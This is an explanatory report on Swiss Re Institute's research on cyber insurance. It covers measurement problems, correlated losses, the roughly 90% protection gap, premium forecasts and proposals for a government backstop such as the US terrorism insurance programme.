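# Swiss Re Institute on cyber risk, its insurability and AI-enabled attacks

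## Cyber insurance and the 2017 sigma study

Cyber insurance covers losses from attacks on a company's computer systems or data, or from failures of those systems. The insurers that sell it pass on part of the risk by buying their own insurance from reinsurers. A reinsurer may take a fixed share of an insurer's premiums and claims (proportional reinsurance), or it may pay only once the insurer's losses pass an agreed amount (non-proportional reinsurance). Either way, a reinsurer covers many insurers, so a single event can lead to claims from several of them. Swiss Re, founded in Zurich in 1863, is one of the world's largest reinsurers.

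*Cyber risks* (Bundt, 2019), a presentation by Swiss Re's then head of cyber, sorts the usual cover into three groups. First-party cover pays for the policyholder's own losses: income lost while systems are down (business interruption), the cost of restoring data, and extortion. Third-party cover pays when others, such as customers whose private data leaked, hold the company liable. Most policies also pay for help after an incident, such as forensic investigators, letters to the people affected and public relations. A hotel chain whose booking system stopped working would claim for lost bookings under first-party cover, and would use third-party cover if guests sued over stolen card details. Insurers exclude some items, including war, bodily injury and property damage, or cover them only as an extra. Every policy has a limit, the most it will pay.

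Swiss Re launched the Swiss Re Institute on 1 March 2017 to bring its research together, according to the company's *Despite Its Complexities, Insurers Can Come To Grips With Cyber Risk* (2017). The Institute took over sigma, Swiss Re's numbered series on insurance markets and risks, and also publishes studies outside that series, called "expertise publications". Swiss Re counted 54 sigma, expertise and risk research publications in the Institute's first year. The company's business units publish separately. Press reports tend to credit both the Institute's and the business units' work to "Swiss Re", although a sigma study and an underwriting unit's market commentary have different authors and purposes.

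Swiss Re Institute has a commercial interest in cyber risk. Swiss Re Institute's *About us* gives its mission as supporting "profitable risk taking for Swiss Re and its clients". Its owner, Swiss Re, sells cyber reinsurance to insurers, on the terms outlined in *Cyber risks*, and sells cover directly to companies through Swiss Re Corporate Solutions' *Cyber Excess Insurance*. Swiss Re gains if more firms buy cyber cover and if governments take on the losses it would rather not carry. Research that finds the risk large, growing and, at the extreme, uninsurable supports both interests. Swiss Re's underwriters did act on concern about the risk, though. In 2017 Bundt described "quite hard underwriting guidelines" in Intelligent Insurer's *Swiss Re's head of cyber explains the reinsurer's cautious approach*.

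### Why cyber risk is hard to measure

The Institute's first publication was sigma 1/2017, "Cyber: getting to grips with a complex risk". Policy limits at the time ran from about USD 5 million to USD 100 million, according to Swiss Re's *Cyber* (2017), the company's English summary. Darren Pain and Jonathan Anchen wrote the study, and the full text is also available in Spanish as Swiss Re's *Cibernética* (2017). They put worldwide cyber premiums at USD 2–3 billion in 2015, most of it from the United States, where insurers had sold the first specialised policies in the late 1990s. (By 2021 premiums had reached USD 10 billion, on a later estimate by Swiss Re Institute (2022).)

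Their starting point is the method actuaries use for most risks. From past records an actuary estimates two probability distributions, one for frequency (how many loss events happen in a year) and one for severity (how much a single event costs). The year's total loss is then

S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

where N is the random number of events and each X is the random cost of one of them. A computer can draw a value for N, draw that many costs, add them up, and repeat the exercise many thousands of times. The results form a distribution of yearly totals. Its average is the core of the premium. Its upper end, for example the total that only one year in a hundred exceeds, indicates how much capital the insurer needs. The calculation also requires an assumption about dependence, meaning whether one loss makes others more likely.

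Swiss Re identifies three obstacles to using this method for cyber risk, which affect different parts of the formula. Scarce data weakens the estimates of both N and X. Companies may not know they have been attacked, and those that do often keep quiet out of embarrassment or fear of inviting more attacks. The 2014 theft of Yahoo users' data, for example, came to light about two years later. Companies also had no common format for recording incidents. The record may still be long enough to cover most realistic outcomes for routine data breaches, but for rare, severe events it is only one sample of what could have happened. If few such events appear in that sample, people are more likely to underestimate the danger.

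Even with better records, past incidents would become less useful as a guide to future ones, because hackers respond to the newest defences and companies respond to the newest attacks. Earthquake modellers don't face this problem, since faults don't adapt to building codes. The 2017 sigma study warns that even a small shift in the balance between hackers and companies could greatly change the frequency and severity of attacks. It mentions in passing that attackers could use AI to search software for weaknesses.

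The remaining obstacle is that cyber losses can occur together. This one breaks the assumption about dependence, and it matters most to a reinsurer.

### What 921 incidents cost

The best loss data in the study come from Sasha Romanosky, a policy researcher at the RAND Corporation, who used a private database of 12,000 incidents. About one in thirteen of these, 921 incidents between 2005 and 2014, had public cost estimates.

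| Type of incident | Number | Mean cost (USD million) | Median cost (USD million) | Largest cost (USD million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data breach | 602 | 5.87 | 0.17 | 572 |
| Compromised systems, including denial of service and extortion | 36 | 9.17 | 0.33 | 100 |
| Privacy violation by the company itself | 234 | 10.14 | 1.34 | 750 |
| Phishing, identity theft and card skimming | 49 | 19.99 | 0.15 | 710 |
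| All | 921 | 7.84 | 0.25 | 750 |

Half of the 921 incidents cost USD 250,000 or less, but the mean cost is USD 7.84 million, about 31 times that. The incidents cost roughly USD 7.2 billion in total, and the most expensive incidents in each of the four categories add up to USD 2.1 billion, or nearly 30% of it. Without those four, the mean falls to about USD 5.5 million.

This makes pricing difficult, because premiums have to cover the mean cost, which depends on cases that a given insurer has probably never seen. An insurer whose own claims file held a random 100 of the 921 incidents would have a 63% chance of missing all four of the largest. Its estimate of the mean would then be too low, and nothing in the file would reveal the error. Swiss Re reports that many insurers dealt with the shortage of data by charging companies broadly similar rates whatever their underlying risk, which gives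 companies little reward for being careful.

Romanosky drew a calmer conclusion from the same research. The typical breach cost about USD 200,000 and most incidents cost a company less than 0.4% of its annual revenue, whereas fraud may cost businesses 5% of theirs, according to RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016). On that view, companies that spend little on security may be behaving sensibly. The two readings are compatible because a typical company's loss is near the median, while an insurer with thousands of policies pays close to the mean. The Spanish edition of the sigma study calls USD 200,000 the average cost of a data breach, but that figure is close to the median in its own table and far below the mean.

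The table also gives little information about losses from halted operations. Only 36 of the 921 incidents, about 4%, fall in the category that includes extortion and halted systems, and the costs that RAND lists cover investigation, notification, customer support, credit monitoring and legal action, but not income lost when operations stop. This gap became more serious later because ransomware (malicious software that locks a system until the victim pays) shifted much of the damage to that kind of loss, as Swiss Re Institute observed in 2022.

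Insurers can contain skewed costs by limiting how much each policy pays. A policy with a USD 100 million limit pays at most USD 100 million towards a USD 750 million loss. But these limits don't reduce the number of policies that have to pay in the same week.

### Losses that arrive together

Insurance works by pooling risks. If an insurer covers enough companies whose losses are unrelated, few will claim at the same time and the yearly total becomes predictable. To show which cyber threats fit this model, Swiss Re adapted a table from a 2006 paper by Rainer Böhme and Gaurav Kataria. The table separates correlation within a firm (whether its computers tend to fail together) from correlation between firms (whether they tend to suffer losses together).

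| | Low correlation between firms | High correlation between firms |
|---|---|---|
| **Low correlation within a firm** | Hardware failure | Spyware and phishing |
| **High correlation within a firm** | Insider attack | Worms, viruses and trojans |

A broken disk usually harms one machine. An employee who abuses access rights can bring down nearly every computer in a company but can do little damage outside it. Phishing, in which fraudulent messages trick people into giving up passwords, may catch only a few employees at each company but affect many companies at once. Worms can spread widely both within and between companies because they copy themselves across networks without human help. The Mydoom virus infected an estimated one million Windows computers within five days, according to Cybersecurity Wiki's summary of the 2006 paper *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*.

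Böhme and Kataria separated the two kinds of correlation because they have different economic effects. Correlation within a firm affects whether the firm wants insurance, since it could lose everything at once, while correlation between firms affects what the insurer must charge. Insider attacks are therefore well suited to insurance, because they frighten buyers and are easy for insurers to diversify. Worms frighten buyers just as much, but an insurer cannot spread the risk by adding customers who run the same software.

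Shared technology puts much of cyber risk in the right-hand column. Companies tend to use the same operating systems, security products and other software, so an attack that works on one will often work on others. Cloud computing also links their losses, because one provider's outage can interrupt thousands of customers whose own systems are working. Insurers usually diversify by selling in different countries and industries. That helps against hurricanes but less against cyber losses, because a bank in Spain and a retailer in Canada may depend on the same cloud company.

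Suppose an insurer has 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance every year of a USD 10 million loss. It should expect ten claims a year, or USD 100 million in total. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Swiss Re.

If the losses are independent, the number of claims follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 3.1. In the 1-in-100 year there are 18 claims, costing about USD 180 million, which is unpleasant but manageable. Selling more policies makes bad years easier to manage, because with 10,000 such policies the 1-in-100 year would be only about a quarter worse than the average year.

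If all 1,000 losses instead share one cause, the average loss is still USD 100 million, but the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying USD 10 billion, more than three times the premiums that all cyber insurers worldwide collected in 2015. Selling more policies no longer helps, because each one adds its full USD 10 million to the loss in the same bad year.

Real portfolios fall somewhere between these extremes, and the middle case is in some ways the worst. If only a tenth of each policy's risk comes from the shared cause and the rest is independent, there is a 0.1% chance each year that every policy pays. The average loss remains USD 100 million. The 1-in-100 loss is about USD 170 million, slightly less than under full independence, because the shared event is now too rare to affect that figure. An insurer that watched only this number would think its portfolio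 had become safer. It would be unlikely to learn otherwise from experience, since there is a 98% chance that twenty years would pass without the shared event.

The problem is worse in real insurance than in the example. One event can lead to claims under different kinds of policy, including policies that never mention cyber risk. Insurers call their exposure through such policies silent cyber. Swiss Re noted that the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority had found this exposure to be material. It can also take a long time to work out which claims share a cause, and sometimes nobody ever does. This directly affects the payout when a reinsurance contract pays according to the total loss from one event, because the insurer and reinsurer must agree on what counts as one event.

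Individual companies have little reason to worry about this. *Cyber* (2016), by Swiss Re and the IBM Institute for Business Value, reports a survey of 1,004 companies, which were generally less concerned about interruption from a cloud failure than about other cyber risks. Large cloud providers can afford first-rate security staff, so a company that moves to the cloud may well lower its own chance of a loss. If thousands of companies do the same, the insurer covering them has fewer small losses but faces a larger possible catastrophe.

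When the sigma study was finalized in January 2017, no truly systemic cyber catastrophe had yet caused large-scale claims. Concern about such an event was based on how computer networks are built rather than on past losses of this kind. Still, nearly two-thirds of insurers in one survey cited by Swiss Re considered accumulation, the build-up of losses from a common cause, a significant issue.

### Scenarios, probabilities and the critics

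Insurers had two ways of estimating such losses. In the more common one, the fixed scenario, an insurer describes a specific event, such as a long outage at a major cloud provider, works out which policyholders it would hit, and adds up the claims. In 2015, the insurance market Lloyd's of London asked its syndicates to design three extreme cyber attacks and calculate what each would cost them. The method needs no loss history, and it requires an insurer to find out which customers depend on which providers. But it does not give the probability of the event, so an insurer cannot tell from a USD 50 billion loss estimate alone how much capital to hold against it. *Managing Cyber Insurance Accumulation Risk* (2016), a scenario study by the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies and Risk Management Solutions that sigma draws on, explicitly warns that its scenarios are stress tests, not forecasts.

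Probabilistic models are meant to supply the missing likelihoods by estimating the whole range of losses. Because there is so little loss history, modellers rely on experts to estimate the minimum, maximum and most likely cost of each type of event. They fit an assumed distribution to those three numbers, then run a simulation that combines the events using a further assumption about how far they coincide. Some researchers also estimate how much worse past incidents could have been. The extreme losses depend largely on the assumption about how far events coincide, although the output looks like an ordinary actuarial result. Swiss Re accepts that such results could only be illustrative until fuller loss data existed.

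Some critics thought the whole effort was futile and possibly dangerous. They argued that precise figures for the extreme end of an unknown distribution create false confidence, and that the financial crisis of 2008–2009 had just shown the danger of banks trusting models that understate rare losses. They wanted companies to work instead on systems that can survive shocks nobody predicted.

Swiss Re calls this view too fatalistic, though it agrees that some of the uncertainty may remain however much data or computing power is available, and that no model should have the final word on a decision. It argues that combining partial data, statistics and experienced judgement still works better than judgement alone. It cites natural catastrophe models, which companies began selling in the late 1980s. These have improved ever since, and rival models have moved closer together.

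That precedent is weaker than it looks, because models can converge by sharing assumptions, and because hurricanes do not adapt to defences as attackers do. The study's section on adaptive adversaries is the best argument against expecting cyber models to develop the same way. The more modest claim holds up better, since an insurer that has mapped its customers' shared providers knows something useful even if it cannot estimate the probability that they will fail. For worst cases, the 2017 sigma study says fixed scenarios may be entirely adequate.

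These obstacles persisted. *Cyber Risk Accumulation* (Pain, 2023), written for the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, again lists the lack of meaningful loss history, the human element and complex interdependencies among the difficulties of measuring cyber risk.

Swiss Re's 2017 sigma study argued that progress on cyber risk "should not be dictated by advances in risk modeling" (quoted in Carrier Management, 2017). It proposed common standards for reporting incidents, more data sharing and simpler products for smaller companies, and raised the possibility of a state reinsurer of last resort for the most extreme losses. The study thus urged insurers to sell more cyber cover even though they cannot measure the worst case. Insurers can limit this risk by capping their total exposure to any one provider or piece of software, but such caps also restrict how much cover they can sell.

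## The 2022 study: how much is uninsured, and why

Swiss Re Institute's *Cyber insurance* (November 2022), by Elena Jelmini Cellerini and three colleagues, examines how little of the world's cyber loss is insured and why. Global Reinsurance, a trade magazine, called it "the latest sigma report", but Swiss Re Institute lists it as an expertise publication.

The cyber insurance market had changed a great deal since the 2017 sigma study. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 230,000 computers. A month later NotPetya, malicious software that hackers had hidden in a Ukrainian accounting program, halted operations at multinationals such as the shipping line Maersk. Claims then shifted from leaked data and lawsuits towards companies' own lost income. By 2019 criminal groups were renting ransomware to other criminals, and in 2020 the loss ratio on standalone US cyber policies (claims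 and legal defence costs as a share of premiums) jumped. Insurers raised prices, lowered limits and asked harder questions about security, and some made customers bear up to half of any ransom. The loss ratio fell slightly in 2021, while US cyber premiums rose by 74%.

### The 90% figure

Swiss Re Institute put the protection gap, the part of economic losses that insurance does not cover, at about 90%. It also cited worldwide cyber losses of USD 945 billion a year. Global Reinsurance combined the two numbers, reporting losses of that size with roughly 90% of the risk uninsured. Swiss Re Institute acknowledges in a footnote that the numbers come from different sources and measure different things.

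The USD 945 billion is an estimate for 2020 from the security company McAfee and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In *The Hidden Costs of Cybercrime*, Malekos Smith and Lostri attribute two-thirds of it to financial crime and the theft of intellectual property, such as product designs, though McAfee's press release for the report gives at least 75%. The researchers collected published loss figures, interviewed government officials and adjusted the result by national income. Swiss Re Institute notes that security vendors typically use such worldwide totals to show the need for security spending.

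Much of that total comes from losses that cyber insurers never offered to cover. The 2022 study's list of usual coverages does not include the value of a stolen design. Fraud often falls under separate crime policies, and few cyber insurers cover it directly, according to *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors.

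Premiums of USD 10 billion in 2021 come to about 1% of McAfee's USD 945 billion, which would suggest a gap of 99% rather than 90%. The comparison is loose because premiums also pay for insurers' expenses and profits. If insurers paid out two-thirds of their premiums, or about USD 6.7 billion, a 90% gap would imply total losses of USD 67 billion, a fourteenth of McAfee's figure. Leaving out intellectual property and financial crime would reduce McAfee's total to USD 315 billion, but USD 6.7 billion would still cover only about 2% of it.

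The 90% figure comes from Schanz's *Understanding and Addressing Global Insurance Protection Gaps*, a 2018 brief for the Geneva Association. Schanz relied on two catastrophe scenarios that Lloyd's had modelled with the analytics company Cyence. *Extreme cyber-attack could cost as much as Superstorm Sandy* (Lloyd's, 2017) summarises both scenarios. In one, activists sabotage the software that controls a cloud provider's servers. In the other, an analyst leaves a report on a train, and criminals learn of a flaw in an operating system with 45% of the world market.

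| Scenario | Average economic loss (USD billion) | Average insured loss (USD billion) | Uninsured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud sabotage, large event | 4.6 | 0.62 | 87% |
| Cloud sabotage, extreme event | 53 | 8.1 | 85% |
| Operating system flaw, large event | 9.7 | 0.76 | 92% |
| Operating system flaw, extreme event | 28.7 | 2.1 | 93% |

The uninsured shares follow from the averages, although Lloyd's gives the insured share of the extreme cloud loss as 17%, slightly higher than its averages imply. The range around the averages is also wide, and the extreme cloud loss could be anywhere from USD 15 billion to USD 121 billion. The 90% is therefore an estimate of how much would have gone uninsured in a few hypothetical events in 2017, when the cyber market was about a third of its 2021 size, and does not cover losses in an ordinary year.

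The confusion began before Swiss Re used the number. The Geneva Association's *Insurance Protection Gaps in Cyber and Healthcare*, the press release for Schanz's brief, equates the 90% gap with 0.5% of world GDP. The brief itself uses the 0.5% figure for a separate estimate of USD 400 billion in yearly losses.

The insured share of losses has varied widely in real attacks. NotPetya caused economic losses of USD 10 billion, of which insurers bore more than USD 3 billion, according to *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?*, a 2019 analysis by the insurance data company Verisk. That left about 70% uninsured. For WannaCry, insurers bore USD 50–60 million of USD 4 billion, leaving almost 99% uninsured. Much of the difference came from two companies, whose losses made up more than 80% of NotPetya's insured total.

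Even a reliable figure would overstate the shortfall. Schanz argues that the insurance gap should mean the difference between the cover that makes economic sense and the cover that people buy, which is smaller than the total uninsured loss. A company that can pay for a USD 200,000 breach out of its revenue may be right not to insure against it. The 90% figure does support the narrower claim that victims would bear most of the loss in a large cyber catastrophe. Currat and colleagues cite a newer estimate that 99% of losses are uninsured, but also report estimates of yearly losses ranging from about USD 1 trillion to over USD 10 trillion. A percentage based on such totals can't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

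### Seven conditions for insurability

To explain the gap, Swiss Re Institute assessed cyber risk against seven conditions for private insurance, drawing partly on Baruch Berliner's 1985 work.

| Condition | Verdict in 2022 | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers can estimate the frequency and cost of losses | Weak: little data, secretive victims, changing attacks, immature models | Pooled databases, common standards, a clear definition of a cyberattack |
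| Losses are independent | Weak: one attack can hit many firms and several kinds of policy | Clearer exclusions, including for state-backed acts of war |
| The industry could pay the largest loss | Weak, because of possible catastrophes | Separate catastrophes from attritional losses |
| Losses are moderate on average, and similar ones are frequent | Well established | More buyers in every industry and size of firm; the same separation |
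| Buyers don't hide their risk or grow careless | Improving, with standards still evolving | Coinsurance, security standards, data sharing, help in a crisis |
| Premiums match the risk | Under strain after a sharp rise in losses | Better models; the same separation |
| The industry has enough capital | Enough for attritional losses, too little for catastrophes | Agreement on what counts as a catastrophe |

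Attritional losses are ordinary claims, such as a ransomware attack on a single firm, and cyber insurance does fairly well on these. The fifth condition covers adverse selection, where firms with poor security may be the keenest to buy insurance, and moral hazard, where insured firms may take less care. Insurers deal with adverse selection by checking a firm's defences before selling it a policy, and with moral hazard through coinsurance, which makes the customer pay part of each loss. By 2022 insurers were turning away applicants who gave unsatisfactory answers about ransomware.

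The serious failures concern catastrophes, and most of the remedies reduce what the policy covers. Excluding state-backed attacks removes some of the dependent losses from the policy without making the losses independent. Separating catastrophes from attritional losses leaves insurers with a risk they can carry, but somebody still has to bear the catastrophic losses. Cyber insurance could therefore meet all seven conditions while the gap in catastrophe cover widened, which is why the study's third recommendation involves governments and outside investors.

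### Better data and models

The study's first recommendation was that insurers collect data in a common format and improve their models. Leading cyber insurers had already set up a consortium, CyberAcuView, to gather attack and claims data, and Europe's insurance federation was seeking access to anonymised versions of the breach reports that companies file under EU privacy law. In March 2022 the United States adopted a law that will make operators of critical infrastructure report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24.

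Such data helps most with attritional losses. An insurer with thousands of comparable ransomware claims could estimate how far good backups reduce the cost of a claim and set premiums accordingly. It would learn much less about catastrophes, because the market had still never had a true one. The Institute therefore wants insurers to use scenarios alongside probabilistic models, as it did in 2017.

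In 2026 Currat and colleagues still found loss data scarce, fragmented and opaque. The catastrophe models come from three major vendors and may give different results for the same set of policies. Currat and colleagues could not tell whether the lack of data leads insurers to charge too much or too little, and they warn that fuller reporting could prompt insurers to raise prices or restrict cover.

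Competition may also discourage data sharing. Swiss Re's in-house database of insurers' exposures, the Cyber Data Lake, represents about 70% of the world market, according to the company's *Reality check on the future of the cyber insurance market*. A reinsurer with that much private information has less to gain from a common pool than its smaller rivals do.

### War, attribution and silent cyber

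The second recommendation was clearer and more uniform policy wording, and war is the hardest case. Insurers exclude war because its losses could be enormous, but a state can sabotage foreign companies without declaring war. In November 2021 the Lloyd's Market Association published clauses that exclude cyber war and cyber operations, and Lloyd's required its insurers to use these or similar exclusions from 31 March 2023. The change also affects insurers outside Lloyd's, because several insurers often share one programme of cover and their terms have to be compatible.

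Exclusions of this kind depend on who carried out the attack. No simple technical test can establish that, and some hackers sell their services to both states and criminals. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, malicious code reached about 30,000 customers through a software company's routine updates over seven months, and the attack was only later attributed to Russian state hackers. A manufacturer whose factories have stopped needs the insurance money long before anyone establishes who was responsible.

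Some insurers have therefore begun to define the problem by the size of the event. Chubb created separate terms for widespread events, and Beazley planned lower limits for catastrophic attacks that have a "major detrimental impact" on a state's functioning. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, had proposed in 2020 that insurers use two exclusions, one for catastrophes and one for war-related or state-sponsored attacks.

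Policy wording based on an attack's size is closer to what insurers fear, since a criminal's worm could ruin them as easily as an army's. It also makes attribution less important. But it creates a new uncertainty for customers, because their payout may now depend on how many other companies the same attack hits.

Clearer wording also reduces silent cyber. Two years after NotPetya, Verisk reported that about 85% of the attack's insured loss had fallen on property policies that neither included nor excluded cyberattacks. That percentage is a poor guide to the next event because it depends heavily on how the two companies with the largest losses had arranged their insurance. Still, insurers were paying for a risk they had never priced. In November 2019 the Lloyd's Market Association introduced clauses to address this in property and marine policies.

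These clauses protect insurers, but they can widen the protection gap. If property insurers had excluded cyberattacks before NotPetya and no customer had bought other cover, the insured loss would have been about USD 450 million rather than USD 3 billion, and the uninsured share would have risen from about 70% to more than 95%. Clearer wording narrows the gap only if customers notice the cover they have lost and buy a cyber policy to replace it.

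### Why premiums fell short of USD 23 billion

Swiss Re Institute expected cyber premiums to grow by 20% a year, from USD 10 billion in 2021 to USD 23 billion in 2025, although that increase would take growth of 23% a year (20% would give about USD 21 billion). In November 2024, Swiss Re's cyber reinsurance team put 2025 premiums at USD 16.6 billion in *Reality check*. Intelligent Insurer's *Cyber may slow to 8% growth in 2025; drivers in constant flux* (2024) credited that analysis to the Institute.

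The team revised the figure again in September 2025, to USD 15.6 billion, in Swiss Re's *Shifting cyber insurance growth into the next gear*, about a third below the 2022 forecast. An older Swiss Re forecast of USD 18 billion, which Schanz quoted in 2018, was closer. Swiss Re's projection for 2026 has stayed at USD 16.4 billion, first in Araullo's *Cyber insurance premiums surpass US$15bn, but rate deterioration to continue* (2025) and then in the reinsurance team's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* (2026).

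Falling prices explain much of the shortfall. Premium income is the amount of cover sold multiplied by its price, and its growth between 2020 and 2022 came mainly from higher prices. High prices attracted new insurers, and competition then drove prices down. Swiss Re reports four consecutive years of price declines, including falls of about 13% in 2025 and 5% in 2026. If prices had stayed at their 2024 level and customers had bought the same amount of cover, premiums in 2026 would have been about USD 19.8 billion, though customers would probably have bought less at those prices.

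The sharpest reversal was in the United States, the largest market. Premiums there grew by nearly 61% in 2021 (a figure that includes some foreign insurers) but by less than 2% in 2023, and they fell by 7% in 2024, according to the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators.

Premiums are therefore a poor measure of protection. They rose sharply from 2020 to 2022 while insurers were cutting limits. In 2026 they are growing by about 5% while prices fall by 5%, which implies that cover is growing by about 11%. Comparing premiums with losses would have made the gap seem to narrow quickly from 2020 to 2022 and hardly move in 2026.

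The price falls are also evidence against part of the 2022 diagnosis. Jérôme Haegeli, Swiss Re's chief economist, told the press that limited insurability restrained capacity, "leading to a protection gap of around 90%", as Global Reinsurance reported. But by 2025 Swiss Re said supply exceeded demand, and most small firms still had no cover. For ordinary losses, a shortage of willing buyers now explains more of the gap than a shortage of capital. Currat and colleagues also give more weight to demand than to supply. Haegeli's explanation remains plausible for catastrophes, the only area where the study had found too little capital.

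Reinsurers disagree about how fast cyber premiums will grow. Munich Re, a competitor of Swiss Re, expected premiums to double by 2030, growing more than 10% a year, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Swiss Re considers the industry's more ambitious forecasts unlikely and projects premiums of USD 17.1 billion for 2027.

### Who lacks cover in 2026

Munich Re's *From gap to gains* points out that the protection gap includes both firms with no cover and firms with too little. Swiss Re's 2026 report has figures on both, and they are more useful than a single worldwide percentage.

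| Size of firm | Penetration (share buying cyber cover) | Premiums in 2026 (USD billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | 5–10% | 4.9, together with small and medium |
| Small and medium | 10–20% | Included above |
| Mid-market | 40–50% | 4.1 |
| Large | 60–70% | 7.4 |

In 2025 Swiss Re gave the same ranges for the two smallest groups and based them on North American and European data, so penetration elsewhere may well be lower. Penetration also doesn't measure how much cover a firm has. Micro firms tend to add cyber cover to another policy, and in the United States the cyber part of such packages cost USD 480 on average in 2021, compared with USD 12,161 for a standalone policy.

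Many small firms believe they are too small to interest an attacker. Others find the policies expensive or the security questionnaires confusing, and their brokers may know little about the subject. Swiss Re recommends simpler policies with lower limits, automated checks instead of long questionnaires, and sales through digital platforms or as part of other business insurance.

The cost of going without insurance is hard to judge. In 2022 Swiss Re Institute estimated that an incident costs a small or medium firm 0.33% of its yearly revenue on average, three times the share for a large firm. For a firm with revenue of USD 84 million, the average in its sample, that is about USD 280,000. The same study repeats an estimate that half of small firms close within six months of an attack, which is hard to reconcile with losses of that size. Some small firms surely do face ruin, but the average loss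 is a weaker reason to buy insurance than the closure figure suggests.

Large companies buy cyber cover with limits that average about USD 120 million in the United States and USD 90 million in Europe, too low to cover the largest losses. Over the past five years, Swiss Re counted an average of ten losses a year above USD 120 million, mostly from ransomware, data breaches and privacy violations. The 2019 data breach at Capital One, an American bank, cost more than USD 400 million, so a policy with a USD 120 million limit would have covered less than a third of it.

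Swiss Re concludes that some large companies may need to double their limits, partly because growing use of AI could push losses beyond past benchmarks. Higher limits would also bring more business to reinsurers such as Swiss Re. The count of ten is based on an average limit rather than the limits of the companies that suffered the losses. A bank with a hundred million customers probably buys more cover than the average company, while others among the ten may have had no cyber policy.

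## Proposals for a government backstop

Swiss Re has long suggested a government backstop for catastrophes that private insurers cannot cover, under which the government would commit to paying part of insured losses above an agreed level. Its 2017 study said there "may be a case" for one in events such as widespread disruption to critical infrastructure, and compared it to state support for terrorism insurance. Intelligent Insurer reported the study under a stronger headline, *Cyber risk needs government as insurer of last resort*.

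In 2022 Swiss Re Institute suggested that insurers and a fund backed by one or more governments could split the cover for systemic risks. It left open how the fund would be structured, who would finance it, whether insurers would have to join and which attacks it would cover. Eric Schuh, Swiss Re's global head of property and casualty solutions, has since said in Insurance Day's *Now is the time for action on a cyber backstop* that the need for a backstop is as urgent as ever. The web text of Swiss Re's September 2026 cyber report contains no such call. Swiss Re said in 2025 that the supply of cyber cover exceeded demand, which may make a backstop seem less urgent to reinsurers.

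### How the US terrorism programme would pay

Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, US commercial policies normally covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers about USD 60 billion in today's money, and insurers and reinsurers then cut back on terrorism cover. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover and has the Treasury reimburse part of what they pay out, with no charge in advance. *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) sets out the current terms.

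Suppose terrorists disable a widely used piece of software, and ten US insurers each face USD 1 billion in claims. The insurers first pay their customers as the policies require. Under the programme's actual rules, the Treasury contributes only if the Treasury Secretary certifies the attack as terrorism and the year's total passes USD 200 million. Certification requires more than USD 5 million in insured damage. The USD 10 billion in claims exceeds both amounts.

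Each insurer then bears a deductible, or retention, equal to 20% of the premiums it earned the year before from every kind of insurance the programme covers, including commercial property and liability. The Treasury pays 80% of the insurer's claims above that amount. Suppose five of the ten insurers specialise in cyber and the other five are large companies that sell many kinds of cover.

| | Each specialist insurer | Each diversified insurer |
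|---|---|---|
| Covered premiums in the previous year | USD 1 billion | USD 10 billion |
| Deductible (20%) | USD 200 million | USD 2 billion |
| Claims from the attack | USD 1 billion | USD 1 billion |
| Claims above the deductible | USD 800 million | None |
| Treasury's share (80%) | USD 640 million | None |
| Insurer's own cost | USD 360 million | USD 1 billion |

The Treasury pays USD 3.2 billion in total and the insurers bear USD 6.8 billion. The diversified insurers receive nothing, because their deductibles reflect all the property and liability business they sell. Covered premiums came to USD 314.1 billion in 2024, so the industry's deductibles total about USD 63 billion, about four times the cyber premiums insurers collected worldwide in 2025. If a cyber loss fell on insurers in proportion to their covered premiums, it would have to exceed about USD 63 billion before the Treasury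 paid anything.

The combined exposure of the government and the insurers is also capped at USD 100 billion a year, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Policyholders would bear any loss above the cap.

Afterwards the Treasury has to recover money through a surcharge on premiums in the covered lines. The compulsory amount is

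1.4 × (R − U)

where U is the loss that insurers bore themselves and R is the total insured loss or about USD 53.3 billion (the 2025 figure), whichever is smaller. In the example R is USD 10 billion and U is USD 6.8 billion, so the Treasury recovers USD 4.48 billion, more than it paid. The surcharge would amount to about 1.4% of one year's covered premiums, and it would also fall on business that has nothing to do with cyber.

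Taxpayers are more exposed in a very large event. If insured losses reached USD 100 billion and insurers bore USD 40 billion, the Treasury would pay the other USD 60 billion and recover only about USD 18.6 billion of it through the compulsory surcharge. It could choose to recover the rest through an additional surcharge of no more than 3%.

The programme also fits cyber risk poorly because it covers only attacks that count as terrorism. Treasury guidance from 2016 confirmed that it includes cyber liability insurance, but an ordinary criminal's ransomware would not qualify, and neither would an accident such as the outage of July 2024, which began with the security company CrowdStrike. The Treasury also reimburses only what insurers owe under their policies, so if a policy excludes state-backed attacks, the government has no claim to share.

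The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank, told the Treasury that terrorism is probably a fraction of the risk that companies want to insure. It recommended a separate federal reinsurance programme for cyber.

No attack has ever met the conditions for certification, so the programme has never made a payment. Terrorism cover has been widely available and largely affordable while the government's promise has been in place, but the programme's record doesn't show how quickly or smoothly the Treasury would settle a large claim.

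### Collecting the money first

Insurers in Pool Re, Britain's terrorism reinsurer, build up a common reserve before any attack, and the government guarantees the pool in case the reserve runs out. Business Executives for National Security, an American group, wants Congress to copy this design for cyber risk. Its *Public-Private Partnership Approach to a Federal Cyber-Insurance Backstop* proposes that the private sector repay in full, over time, anything the Treasury pays.

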